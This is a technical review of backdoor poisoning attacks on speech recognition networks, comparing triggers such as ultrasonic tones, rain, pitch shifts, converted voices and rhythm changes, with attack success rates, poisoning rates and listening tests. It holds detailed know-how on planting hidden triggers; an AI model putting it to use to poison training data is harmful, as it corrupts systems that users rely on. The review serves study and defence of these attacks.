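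The attack success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the length of the tone. Koffas and colleagues explain this by the number of frames the tone affects. Their software cut the sound into frames 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. Away from the edges of the clip, a sound that lasts *d* milliseconds overlaps on average

(d + 25) / 10

frames. A 20-millisecond tone thus reaches four or five of the roughly 100 frames in a clip, and a 250-millisecond tone reaches 27 or 28.

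The team also split the tone into five equal pieces and spread them across the clip. For short tones, this worked much better than one unbroken tone of the same total length.

| Total length of the tone | Frames reached in one piece | Frames reached in five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 40 ms | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| 80 ms | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 250 ms | 27.5 | 37.5 |

Splitting the tone always adds about ten frames to the number that contain it, which more than triples the count for a 20-millisecond tone but raises it by only about a third for a 250-millisecond one. Splitting helped with the large CNN only at 20 milliseconds, which fits this pattern. Each piece fills less of its frames, so the signal in each frame is weaker, but it still stands out in an otherwise empty frequency range.

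The tone's position made little difference to the CNNs when the tone was long. In the small CNN, a short tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, where the spoken word usually is. Warden used a tool that kept the loudest second of each original recording, which tends to centre the word. The tone and the speech occupy different frequencies, but every MFCC combines energy from all the bands, so both change the same numbers. In the LSTM, an unbroken tone worked best at the end of the clip.

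### The test on a phone

To test the attack outside the computer, Koffas and colleagues put a small backdoored CNN in an Android app that recognises ten words. They used their strongest settings, a one-second tone and 80 altered training clips. They played the tone from a laptop or from cheap home cinema speakers, with the phone next to the speaker or up to 1.5 metres away.

In a silent room, the laptop activated the backdoor reliably only when the phone was right beside it. The home cinema speakers activated it more than 80% of the time from up to one metre away. When someone spoke one of the other nine words at the same time, the attack generally failed because the tone was quieter than the voice. It succeeded more often if the person spoke softly or was further from the phone.

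The attack could therefore make the app register "off" when nobody was speaking, but it could not reliably turn a spoken "go" into "off". The backdoor may not fully explain the result in silence, because a network that can output only ten words must divide its probability among them whatever the input, and it may produce one of them more often than the others in a quiet room. Playing the same tone to a clean copy of the network would show how often "off" appears without a backdoor, but the team reports no such test.

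### Rain, whistles and birdsong

Xin and colleagues (2023) chose triggers that people hear but ignore. They used rain, a whistle and a bird call, and compared these with random noise and a 21 kHz tone. They trained a CNN and an LSTM on 22,384 clips of ten words from the second version of Speech Commands. They also trained a small CNN on a collection of eating sounds to tell 20 foods apart.

In the main comparison, the trigger lasted as long as the clip and the poisoning rate was 5%. The table gives the results for Speech Commands. Without poisoning, the CNN's accuracy was 92.82% and the LSTM's was 92.94%.

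| Trigger | CNN: attack success rate | CNN: clean accuracy | LSTM: attack success rate | LSTM: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 99.22% | 92.24% | 97.74% | 90.78% |
| Whistle | 99.94% | 93.02% | 99.97% | 92.42% |
| Bird call | 99.38% | 92.95% | 96.13% | 91.18% |
| Random noise | 100.00% | 92.68% | 99.98% | 89.98% |
| 21 kHz tone | 14.58% | 90.88% | 2.45% | 89.54% |

The everyday sounds worked almost every time. On the eating sounds, all five triggers had success rates above 96%.

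The failure of the 21 kHz tone on Speech Commands confirms the sampling limit, since this time nobody had converted the clips to a higher rate. The tone disappeared from the recordings, leaving about 5% of the training clips with a wrong label and no tone. This would also explain the two clean accuracy figures that are the lowest in their columns. The paper's description of the data gives the sampling rate of Speech Commands as 44.1 kHz, but its discussion of the results gives 16 kHz, which agrees with Warden.

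With everyday sounds, the backdoor did not harm the CNN's ordinary performance, but the LSTM lost 2.16 percentage points of accuracy with rain and 1.76 with the bird call. Xin and colleagues still conclude that the backdoor does not harm ordinary performance. They report no repeated runs, so some of the LSTM's losses could be chance. In experiments by Koffas and colleagues, a clean LSTM's accuracy on ten words varied by about 1.2 points from run to run.

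Xin and colleagues then used rain to test one factor at a time:

- **Poisoning rate:** The attack success rate passed 90% on both networks when they altered 2% of the training clips.
- **Duration:** A tenth of a second of rain was enough for a success rate above 90%. It took 0.8 seconds to come close to 100%.
- **Loudness:** With the rain at a tenth of its original amplitude, which makes it 20 decibels quieter, the success rate was still above 85%. It was close to 100% at eight tenths.

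These results do not show what happens when a trigger is short, quiet and rare at once, as an attacker who wants to stay hidden would prefer. They also do not show whether the trigger's position matters, because the rain always started at the beginning of the clip.

In the main experiments, the team added the same waveform to every altered clip, so the model may have learned one recording of rain rather than what rain sounds like. They say that the natural sound will activate the backdoor automatically, but a different shower has a different waveform and may not. The best support for their claim is a smaller test in which the altered clips were recordings of people speaking while cicadas sang outside. The attack success rate stayed high, although neighbouring cicadas on a summer day probably sound more alike than rain on a window and rain on a car roof.

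### When the labels stay correct

Xin and colleagues also tried clean-label poisoning, adding the trigger only to clips that already had the target label. With about 1,000 altered clips, or 5% of the training set, the attack success rate on the CNN was above 90%, but the LSTM needed more altered clips.

The same kind of attack was much weaker in a later experiment, described in *FlowMur* (2023). Researchers added a whistle to clips of the target word and left the labels correct. By default they altered 70% of those clips, or about 7% of the training set if ten words are equally common. On Speech Commands, the attack success rate was 36% when the whistle's position was fixed in training and 57% when it varied. On a dataset of Persian football terms, the rates were 26% and 56%.

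The trigger's length may explain part of the gap. Xin and colleagues normally used a sound as long as the clip, while the default in the later test was half as long. The researchers found that success rose with length, and that the two versions of the attack gave increasingly similar results as the whistle approached the length of the clip, which left fewer places to put it.

Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant because the network can do well in training without learning the trigger. When a clip of "off" with an added whistle is labeled "off", the word alone is enough to predict the label, though the network may still learn that whistles go with "off". If the clip says "go" but is labeled "off", the word suggests the wrong label, and only the whistle helps the network predict the one it was given.

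*FlowMur* avoids this by designing the sound instead of picking one. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar speech and adjusts a faint noise until adding it anywhere in a clip pushes the substitute towards the target word. With correct labels, this raised the attack success rate on Speech Commands to 99.83%. Such a noise is close to a universal adversarial perturbation, so some of this success may not come from the poisoning.

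The same experiments give a better measure of loudness, because they compare the trigger with the speech around it. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the trigger)

A trigger 30 decibels quieter than the speech has a thousandth of its power. The designed noise worked well at that level, but its success rate began to fall when the researchers made it quieter. Xin and colleagues give loudness only as a fraction of the original rain recording's, so rain at a tenth of its original loudness could be clearly audible under a quiet speaker and inaudible under a loud one.

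### Why a repeated sound is easy to learn

A tone or a fixed recording of rain is nearly the same every time, whereas recordings of "off" differ in voice, accent, speed and microphone. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* compares backdoor triggers to shortcuts, the accidental patterns that networks often use in place of the features people intended. For instance, a network might learn to recognise horses by the grass they stand on. A backdoor trigger differs in that someone adds the pattern deliberately.

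Training records support this account, though most are from image models. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, in nine attacks, a network's error fell much faster on triggered training examples than on clean ones. In six of them, the error on triggered examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most cases, and the difference was larger with stronger triggers and higher poisoning rates. It attributes this to triggered examples all pulling the network towards one class, while clean examples pull it towards many. In some tests with the patch triggers from *BadNets*, however, the network learned the triggered examples more slowly than the clean ones and the backdoor still worked.

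In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong a trigger has to be. Their model has two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class's training examples, adds a fixed pattern of strength α to each, and relabels them as the other class.

A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, gives the pattern a weight proportional to πα. When the trigger appears in a test example, it again has strength α, so it pushes the example towards the wrong class by an amount proportional to

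πα × α = πα²

A network that learns its own features can develop a detector that responds to the square of the pattern's strength. The detector's weight grows with πα² and its response with α², so the push is proportional to

πα² × α² = πα⁴

If the attacker can alter only a hundredth as many examples, the trigger has to be ten times as strong to have the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong for the network that learns features. On images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class altered, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

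This matches the trade-off in the ultrasonic experiment, in which a longer tone made up for fewer altered clips. But Seddik and Seddik tested the theory on synthetic data and images, and the exact powers may not hold for sound. It is also unclear what a trigger's strength means in a recording, since making it longer may not have the same effect as making it louder.

### Why some networks learn it less readily

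In both early experiments, the LSTM was harder to backdoor than the CNNs. Koffas and colleagues found lower attack success rates for the LSTM even though they altered up to 160 clips, twice as many as for the CNNs. Worse learning in general does not explain this, since the LSTM's clean accuracy on 30 words was 91.45%, against 87.58% for the small CNN.

The attention layer may be part of the explanation. Koffas and colleagues examined a backdoored LSTM trained with 200 altered clips and found that its attention did not focus on a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip. If the network gives most weight to the moments that contain speech, a brief sound elsewhere has little influence. A convolutional detector, by contrast, responds to a small pattern wherever it occurs in the clip.

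In tests of the designed noise on Speech Commands, the attack again succeeded least often on a recurrent network, the family that includes the LSTM. Success rates were 92% to 94% on that network and 95% to 100% on three convolutional networks. This gap is too small to protect anyone, and in the results of Xin and colleagues, a whistle at 5% poisoning worked on the LSTM 99.97% of the time. The differences between networks matter mainly when few clips are altered or the trigger is brief.

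A network's final layers can determine whether a trigger has to be in a particular place. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) used a 7 kHz tone in 16 kHz recordings and trained each network ten times. In a standard large CNN, the backdoor worked only if the tone was in the same position as in training. When they replaced some of the final layers with global average pooling, the tone worked at the beginning, middle or end. Global average pooling averages each detector's output over the whole clip, which preserves how strongly a pattern occurred but not when.

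The same change had a different effect on a small CNN, because it cut the number of adjustable values from about 322,000 to 26,000. On 30 words, the backdoor then failed even when the tone was in the same position as in training. The network seems to have had too little capacity to store a rule that only a few examples supported. Clean accuracy also fell from 88.06% to 85.75%, which is a drawback of using such a small network as a defence.

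### What the speech-command design leaves out

A backdoor attack is easier when the model can only answer with one of ten words. The 12-class version of the task adds silence and unknown words, and a network trained on it has learned to ignore background noise. Rain and birdsong are usually background noise, so they are harder to use as triggers in that version.

Tests on one-second clips also don't show how well a trigger would work in continuous audio. Warden's baseline network labelled 88.2% of single clips correctly but detected only 49.0% of the words in a continuous stream of words and noise, and it labelled some of those wrongly. In a stream, a short trigger can fall between two of the windows the network analyses or miss the word it should change. Warden also asked volunteers to record alone with the door closed, so the clips contain little of the background talk that a device in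 a kitchen or car would pick up.

The attacker in these experiments also knows the task and the list of words, and picks a target from that list. This is realistic for someone who poisons a public dataset of commands, but less so for someone who tampers with a general speech model that other people will adapt to their own tasks. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) studies the second case, with sounds such as a siren and a barking dog as triggers. The attacker there can't know which labels will exist, so the trigger makes the model's output worse on nine tasks instead of forcing a chosen answer.

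Later work has also moved beyond fixed lists of words. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) used environmental sounds to make Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, produce whole phrases, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. It found no clear link between trigger length and attack success rate, unlike the experiments on commands. The linear relationship that Koffas and colleagues measured may therefore be specific to small networks, one-second clips and very few altered examples.

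## How can a change in pitch, voice or rhythm act as a trigger?

A change in pitch, voice or rhythm can act as a trigger because a network can learn what altered recordings have in common even when they share no sound. With an added trigger, the attacker mixes the same waveform *t* into every chosen recording *x*:

T(x) = x + t

When the trigger is a fixed sound *t* added to each recording, subtracting the original from the altered recording always leaves *t*. With a speech-property trigger, the attacker applies the same operation T to every recording x, and the difference T(x) − x depends on the recording. If T raises the pitch, an altered "go" and an altered "seven" share no stretch of waveform. But both have their energy at unusually high frequencies, and a network that detects this makes fewer errors on the poisoned data.

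Developers can train a speech model on altered copies of recordings, such as faster or noisier ones, with the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the alteration. If the altered copies have a false label instead, the model learns to give that label whenever the alteration is present. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on this effect.

In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that just before a backdoored network's final layers, its representations of ordinary clips formed one group per word, while those of triggered clips formed a single separate group whatever the word. The network can also use the word and the trigger together. In another test, the team gave each of ten words a different false label, which a network can reproduce only by recognising both. With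 15% of the data altered, the attack success rate ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the word. It was lowest for "go" and "no", which sound alike. A network that mistakes a triggered "no" for "go" gives the false label meant for "go", which counts as a failure.

### Pitch

A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, and raising a recording by *n* semitones multiplies every frequency in it by 2^(n/12). For five semitones the factor is about 1.33, so 200 hertz becomes 267 and 3,000 hertz about 4,000. On a mel-spectrogram with 80 bands up to 8,000 hertz, energy at 200 hertz moves up by about two bands and energy at 3,000 hertz by about eight.

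This operation also raises the resonances of the vocal tract, as if the speaker were smaller. The pitch of a man's voice might rise from 120 to 160 hertz, which is still fairly low, while its resonances become those of a child. Few real speakers have that combination, so it gives the network something to detect besides high pitch.

In the first pitch attack on spoken commands, *PBSM*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raised the pitch of the whole clip and put a very short, high-pitched signal next to its loudest part. The name stands for "pitch boosting and sound masking". Masking occurs when a loud sound makes a quieter one nearby harder to hear.

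The short signal worked better than the change in pitch on a convolutional network. When the team added an LSTM layer, the signal alone hardly worked with less than 1% of the data altered, and the change in pitch did better. Together, the signal and the change in pitch reached an average success rate close to 90% on three networks at that poisoning rate, using ten words from Speech Commands. Accuracy on clean audio changed by 0.64 percentage points on average.

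The 2023 experiments measured each part separately, again on ten words and with 1% of the data altered. The table shows the attack success rate on an LSTM, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network designed for images), the Keyword Transformer (which compares all parts of a clip with one another) and EAT (a general audio network).

| Trigger | LSTM | ResNet-18 | Keyword Transformer | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
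| Pitch raised by 1 semitone | 5.13% | 33.61% | 38.17% | 37.91% |
| Pitch raised by 3 semitones | 70.61% | 69.70% | 79.08% | 46.17% |
| Pitch raised by 5 semitones | 80.74% | 85.65% | 82.13% | 73.09% |
| Pitch raised by 7 semitones | 86.09% | 89.35% | 83.19% | 81.61% |
| 5 semitones plus the short signal | 92.11% | 95.78% | 94.39% | 90.13% |

A one-semitone rise probably worked so poorly because it is small compared with the differences between speakers. At five semitones, adding the short signal raised the success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. When Cai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with both the pitch rise and the signal but tested it with the pitch rise alone, the success rate fell from 95.78% to 65.04%. About a third of the successes therefore depended on an added sound, so PBSM is only partly a speech-property trigger.

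### Voice

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices saying the same word at the same pitch and loudness. Voice conversion software changes it while keeping the words, so a recording of one person sounds like another. An attacker can convert clips of "go", "yes" and "seven" from many speakers into a single voice and label them all "stop".

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *VSVC*, trained a voice converter on speakers from a collection of 109 voices. With less than 1% of the ten-word data altered, the attack success rate averaged close to 97% across four networks, and clean accuracy changed by 0.45 points on average. The LSTM, which had resisted short tones in earlier work, learned the voice trigger easily. With 50 altered clips, the success rate was 92%, probably because the voice lasts throughout the word and so appears in many frames of the network's input.

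An attacker can also plant several backdoors by using a different voice for each false label. This works less well if the voices are similar, because the network is trained on nearly the same trigger with different labels. VSVC summarises each voice as a list of numbers, called an x-vector, and picks voices whose lists are far apart. In the 2023 experiments with three voices, this method succeeded 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 88% to 92% for voices picked at random.

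Ye and colleagues, whose Speech Commands result appears above, used a voice converter that needs only one recording of the target voice. They also attacked two speaker recognition networks by altering 1% of the data. The attacks succeeded 100% and 99.94% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.48 and 0.61 points. Speaker recognition may be an easier target because the networks already have to tell voices apart.

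To test what the network had learned, they then trained three backdoors, each with a different trigger voice. They tried to activate each backdoor with speech converted to its trigger voice, speech converted to other voices, and unconverted recordings of the trigger speaker.

| Test speech | Backdoor for voice A | Backdoor for voice B | Backdoor for voice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to voice A | 97.33% | 1.56% | 0.22% |
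| Converted to voice B | 1.34% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| Converted to voice C | 7.74% | 0% | 92.33% |
| Converted to voice D | 1.04% | 0.89% | 0.07% |
| Converted to voice E | 0% | 12.13% | 0% |
| Real speech of the trigger speaker | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network seems to have learned a combination of the speaker's voice and the traces that conversion leaves. If it had learned only the traces, every converted voice would have activated every backdoor. The speaker's real recordings did not work, as they should have if the network had learned only the voice, but they also came from a different collection than the training data, which may have contributed to their failure. Krčo and colleagues showed that a network can learn a natural voice as a trigger if the altered examples contain natural speech.

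### Rhythm and speed

A rhythm trigger changes how long the sounds in a word last. In their method, random spectrogram rhythm transformation (RSRT), Yao and colleagues locate the speech in a clip and edit its mel-spectrogram one frame at a time. They repeat frames to stretch a word and merge neighbouring frames to shorten it. A mel-spectrogram has no phase, so they need a vocoder, a network trained to turn mel-spectrograms back into sound. They then add silence so that the clip keeps its original length.

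They attacked four keyword-spotting networks on both versions of Speech Commands. On the first version, they needed 150 to 200 altered clips to reach success rates above 99.9%, and accuracy fell by 0.47 to 0.65 points. On the second, they needed 250 to 300 clips to reach at least 99%, and accuracy fell by 1.04 to 1.52 points. The attack also worked on three emotion recognition networks and two datasets, with success rates from 97% to almost 100%.

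Every altered clip passed through the vocoder and no clean clip did, so the network could have learned traces of the vocoder instead of the rhythm. A test of different amounts of stretching provides some evidence against this. With 50 altered clips, stretching words to 1.5 times their length gave a success rate of 86.72%, while stretching them to 1.2 times gave 10.67%. The vocoder processed both sets, so the amount of stretching mattered.

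This still does not show that the network learned to recognize slow speech. Stretching a clip by repeating frames leaves pairs of almost identical frames, and more stretching leaves more pairs. A person who speaks slowly produces no such copies. Passing unstretched clips through the vocoder would show how much the vocoder contributes, and recording people saying the words slowly would show whether naturally slow speech activates the backdoor.

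In *Speed Master*, Ye and colleagues used a simpler change on speaker recognition. One version changed the playback speed, usually to 0.8 times normal. This slows the speech and lowers every frequency by 20%, or almost four semitones, so it is a pitch trigger as well. The other version changed only the tempo, using software that overlaps short pieces of the recording to keep the pitch the same.

Changing the playback speed gave success rates of 98.87% to 99.63% across two networks and two datasets, with 0.6% of the data altered. Changing the tempo gave similar rates, from 98.72% to 99.64%, but with 2% altered. Neither reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Tempo alone may be harder to learn, since more of the data was altered, but confirming this would require testing both changes at the same poisoning rate.

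### Loudness

Pitch, timbre and loudness are the main elements of sound, and loudness looks like the least promising trigger. Cai and colleagues left it out of their 2023 attacks because they thought it varied too little to carry enough information. *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, 2025) found that audio language models, which answer questions about sound in text, responded very little to volume as a trigger. Overall volume changes with a speaker's distance from the microphone, so ignoring it should help a model.

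A pattern of changing loudness can work as a trigger where a fixed change in loudness does not. In *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues made speech grow louder and quieter in a regular cycle. The attack success rate was 95% to 98% across four speaker recognition networks and two datasets. A second trigger, which they describe as a slow variation in frequency, reached 97% to 99%. But they say they apply it by multiplying the waveform by a slow wave, which would mainly change loudness, so the two triggers may be more alike than that description implies.

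### Triggers made with speech generators

More recent attacks use generative models to make the altered speech. In *SPBA*, Yao and colleagues transcribe a recording and use a speech language model to generate the same words in the voice or emotion of a sample, so none of the original sound remains. The triggers are a male voice, a female voice, and angry, sad and happy speech.

When the attacker planted all five triggers in each of four keyword-spotting networks, the success rate was at least 99.5%, and accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.84 points. The attacker altered 400 to 500 recordings in total. These results required the gradient balancing described earlier, so the attacker had to control training. Ordinary training needed at least twice as many altered recordings, and the success rate was 96% to 98%, with accuracy falling by 1.19 to 1.47 points.

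*LRBA* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) creates its trigger with VITS, a pre-trained speech synthesis network. Part of VITS is a reversible network that converts between sound features and a hidden representation. The attack rearranges this representation and turns it back into speech, with the rearrangement serving as the trigger. *LRBA* reports high success with very few altered recordings.

In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang and colleagues change the voice in only part of a word. A speech network first turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, which describe both the sounds and the speaker. Software sorts these vectors into groups of similar sounds, and the attacker replaces one group with the closest matches from another speaker. A vocoder then rebuilds the recording. The method allows at most one group per 300 milliseconds of speech, which is far longer than most phonemes. A 600-millisecond word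 therefore has at most two groups, and replacing one might change the voice in about half the word.

One such trigger, which converts only part of the word, succeeded 97.47% to 99.13% of the time on four keyword-spotting networks, about as often as converting the whole word. Each network needed 350 to 450 altered clips, 50 more than for whole-word conversion, as one might expect when less of the recording carries the trigger. Placing the change at the beginning, middle or end made no measurable difference. The published tables give success rates and numbers of altered clips, but not clean accuracy.

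The full attack plants several backdoors and, like *SPBA*, requires control of training. It handles conflicts between tasks differently. Let *c* be the gradient for recognising ordinary speech and *g* the gradient for a backdoor. If the two point partly in opposite directions, so that g · c is negative, training removes the conflicting part of *g*:

g′ = g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) c

If *c* is (2, 0) and *g* is (−1, 3), the result is (0, 3). The backdoor's gradient then no longer directly opposes the gradient for ordinary recognition, which is unchanged. In a test with five backdoors, this raised the success rate by about two percentage points. A second technique, meta-learning, trains the network on a series of backdoor tasks so that it learns new ones faster. It reduced the number of altered clips needed per backdoor by about 100.

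### Do these triggers beat added sounds?

Researchers who introduce speech-property triggers often say that they work better than added sounds, but these researchers also ran almost all the comparisons themselves. The clearest comparison is by Cai and colleagues (2023), because it used the same data, networks and 1% poisoning rate for every attack. They ran each experiment three times. The table gives their attack success rates on ten words. The last column, calculated from their results, is the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

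| Trigger | LSTM | ResNet-18 | Keyword Transformer | EAT | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music or everyday noise (DABA) | 99.76% | 99.87% | 99.54% | 99.21% | 1.13 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 98.61% | 99.33% | 97.13% | 99.12% | 0.27 |
| Short noise (PIBA) | 95.23% | 96.43% | 96.24% | 97.32% | 0.55 |
| Guitar-style effects (JingleBack) | 91.31% | 95.52% | 91.52% | 87.39% | 0.50 |
| Pitch and short signal (PBSM) | 92.11% | 95.78% | 94.39% | 90.13% | 0.20 |
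| Converted voice (VSVC) | 99.61% | 97.57% | 99.22% | 92.32% | 0.21 |

DABA had a higher success rate than the team's own methods, PBSM and VSVC, on every network, and again when the team repeated the experiment with 30 words. The ultrasonic tone beat PBSM in all eight tests and VSVC in six. PBSM and VSVC reduced clean accuracy less than DABA did, but hardly less than the ultrasonic tone. Their main advantage was that people judged their altered clips to sound natural, but judged none of the DABA clips that way.

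The ultrasonic tone might have done even better with other settings. Cai and colleagues used a 100-millisecond tone, as they had in *PBSM* and *VSVC*, although Koffas and colleagues had found that longer tones work better and had used a full second in their strongest tests. In *VSVC*, Cai and colleagues reported that their method beat the tone by 72 percentage points on the LSTM with 50 altered clips. At least part of that gap arises because the converted voice fills the whole word, while the tone lasts a tenth of a second. Even so, the tone did better than VSVC on two of the four networks at low poisoning rates.

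In their paper on rhythm, Yao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about music and everyday noise. They report success rates for DABA of 92.55% on the Keyword Transformer and 93.45% on EAT with 450 altered clips, whereas Cai and colleagues had reached more than 99% on both models with fewer than 240. PBSM did better in Yao's tests than in the earlier experiments, rising from 94.39% and 90.13% to more than 99.7% on both models, so the two teams rank DABA and PBSM in opposite order.

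The rhythm comparison also reports each attack's best result, so the number of altered clips differs between attacks. If all the attacks were equally well tuned, the comparison supports the claim that rhythm triggers need fewer altered clips. It does not support a general advantage over voice conversion, because rhythm changes reduce clean accuracy more on three of the four datasets.

The baselines in *SPBA* are harder to trust. The rows for PIBA and DABA on keyword spotting exactly match those in the rhythm paper in success rate, accuracy loss and number of altered clips on all four networks. But the rhythm results come from the first version of Speech Commands and a larger ResNet, while *SPBA* describes using the second version and ResNet-18. Three of *SPBA*'s four results for the ultrasonic tone also match results on emotion recognition in the rhythm paper. New training runs would almost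 never reproduce so many figures to two decimal places, so these rows are probably not new measurements. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether speech generators make better triggers than added sounds.

The same pattern appears in speaker recognition. In *Speed Master*, changing the playback speed beat DABA in all four tests at the same poisoning rate, by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, though the ultrasonic tone did best in two of them. A trigger based on phase succeeded only 70% to 88% of the time. When Cai and colleagues later used *Speed Master* as a baseline, DABA beat it in seven of eight tests. The two papers' results are easiest to compare for RawNet3 on LibriSpeech, where *Speed Master* had a success rate of 98.87% in the original paper and 94.32% in the later one. The later paper gives its poisoning rate as 0.05, which would be 5%, or eight times as much altered data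 as in the original. Differences in training or trigger settings could explain the lower success rate, but if a change of laboratory can shift results by a few points, gaps of that size between attacks mean little.

### Can ordinary voices activate the backdoor?

Changes in pitch, voice or speed are appealing as triggers partly because people naturally vary in these properties, so an altered recording can pass for a normal one. But as with an edited phoneme, the backdoor might respond either to the property itself or to traces left by the software that changed it. Ordinary speakers could activate the first kind of backdoor, but speaking differently would not be enough to activate the second.

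Clean accuracy puts a rough limit on accidental activation. Suppose a share *q* of ordinary test clips activates the backdoor. One in ten of these already has the target label, and the network would have misclassified a few of the others anyway, so with ten equally common words the loss of accuracy is about

0.9 × q × original accuracy

For VSVC, accuracy fell by an average of 0.21 points from about 93%, which gives a *q* of about 0.25%. The backdoor in *SPBA* cannot have responded to male or female voices in general either, because that would have ruined the model's accuracy. The model must have learned something narrower, such as the particular voice in the sample or the sound of the generator.

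A small average loss in accuracy can still mean a serious problem for a few people. The first version of Speech Commands has 1,881 speakers, and 0.25% of them is about five. If a backdoored model misclassified every command from those five people and none from anyone else, its accuracy would fall by the same small amount. The risk may be greater for new users. If clips from the same speakers are in both the training and test sets, the network has already been trained on correct labels for the voices in the test, including any that resemble the trigger.

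The test by Ye and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether speech without the trigger can activate the backdoor, and its results only partly favor an attacker. Real speech from the trigger speaker never activated the backdoor, but one unrelated converted voice did 12% of the time. The test covered five voices and a speaker recognition network. A keyword-spotting network, which learns to ignore differences between speakers, might distinguish similar voices less well. A similar test for pitch and rhythm would count how often the model gives the attacker's label to unaltered recordings of people with unusually high voices or unusually slow speech.

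## Do listeners notice the triggers?

In published tests, listeners seldom objected to a change in pitch, voice or emotion, but they easily noticed some added sounds. The evidence is thin, because most tests had only 10 or 20 listeners, who judged whether a clip sounded natural, not whether it had been altered. None of these tests used a clip in which one phoneme had replaced another, so the best guide to phoneme triggers is older research on how people hear speech.

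### Why a listener may miss a trigger

Some triggers are outside the range of human hearing. Young adults hear up to about 20 kHz, and the limit falls with age. Koffas and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore make a 21 kHz tone as long as they like without raising suspicion.

A louder sound can also hide a trigger. This effect is called masking, and it is measured by how much one sound raises the quietest level at which a person can hear another. If the quietest whistle someone can hear is 10 decibels in a quiet room but 40 decibels while another person is talking, the speech masks the whistle by 30 decibels. Masking is strongest when the two sounds have similar frequencies, and low sounds mask higher ones better than the reverse. A loud sound can also hide a faint one for about a tenth of a second after the loud sound ends, and for a much shorter time before it starts.

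The pitch attack PBSM relies on masking to hide a short, high-pitched signal. Vowels have most of their energy at lower frequencies, so the masking may be weak. Cai and colleagues argue that raising the pitch of the speech helps hide the signal, but they do not report how loud the signal can be before people hear it.

People may hear a trigger and ignore it because they expect such sounds around them. Xin and colleagues used rain and birdsong for this reason. In *PhantomSound* (2023), which tested an adversarial attack, 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while a loudspeaker played sounds made from pieces of phonemes. At short distances most of them heard the sounds, but fewer than half found them abnormal.

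Finally, a trigger can fall within the normal variation of speech, and a listener who has never heard the original recording has nothing to compare the altered one with. Ye and colleagues make this argument for their speed trigger and add that many people are used to changing playback speed. Krčo and colleagues built a natural-voice backdoor that has no alteration for listeners to hear.

### Why a changed phoneme can pass

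People often hear speech sounds that are missing from a recording. In a 1970 experiment, the psychologist Richard Warren replaced the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough in a recorded sentence. Nineteen of 20 listeners said that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. None of them could say exactly where the cough was. When Warren left a silent gap instead, listeners could locate the gap.

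This effect is called phonemic restoration. The brain uses the rest of the sentence to infer the missing sound, and the cough makes it plausible that the sound was there but covered up. Arthur Samuel later found that the effect is stronger when the noise resembles the missing phoneme.

Warren's listeners noticed the cough, so restoration explains why people can miss the loss of a phoneme, but not why they would miss an added sound. It also applies only partly to phoneme substitution, which Wen and colleagues describe as a covert way to alter recordings. If an attacker changes "stop" to "stob", no noise covers the final consonant, so the listener hears clear evidence of a "b".

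Research on mispronounced words is closer to this case. In 1973, Ronald Cole asked people to listen for mispronunciations and found that they missed more when the wrong consonant was similar to the right one. The sounds "p" and "b" are very similar, since the lips do the same thing in both and they differ mainly in when the vocal cords vibrate.

Listeners also adjust to unusual speech. Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler (2003) played Dutch listeners a sound halfway between "f" and "s". One group heard it in place of the final "f" in about 20 words, and another heard it in place of the final "s". Afterwards, the first group was more likely to classify ambiguous sounds as "f", and the second as "s". This kind of learning helps people understand a new accent. It could also make an altered phoneme less suspicious, because a listener who hears the same odd consonant in several clips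 may attribute it to the way the speaker talks.

Short commands give listeners less context than sentences do, but knowing the list of possible words can make up for this. Someone who knows that a device accepts only ten words will probably hear "stob" as "stop". Finding out whether they would also notice that it sounded odd would require a listening test with phoneme triggers.

### What the listening tests found

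The table shows five tests from papers that introduced new triggers. Four of these triggers appeared earlier in this report. The fifth comes from *EmoAttack* (Yao, Xing and colleagues, 2024), which used software to change the emotion in a voice, for example from neutral to angry.

| Test | Listeners | Clips per listener | Question | Result for the new trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, pitch and short signal (2022) | 20 | 20 triggered | Is it natural and intelligible? Can you hear the signal? | 19 of 20 people found the clips natural and intelligible; nobody heard the signal |
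| Cai and colleagues, converted voice (2022) | 20 | 10 triggered, 10 clean | Which clips are triggered? | Nobody could tell |
| Cai and colleagues, both triggers (2023) | 10 | 5 for each attack | Does it sound natural? | 98% natural for pitch, 100% for voice |
| Ye and colleagues, converted voice (2023) | 10 | 10 triggered, 10 clean | Do both say the same thing? Does either sound abnormal? | Same content; no clip sounded abnormal |
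| Yao and colleagues, converted emotion (2024) | 10 | 30 triggered, 30 clean | Do both say the same thing and sound normal? (0 to 5) | 3.98, against 4.12 for clean speech |

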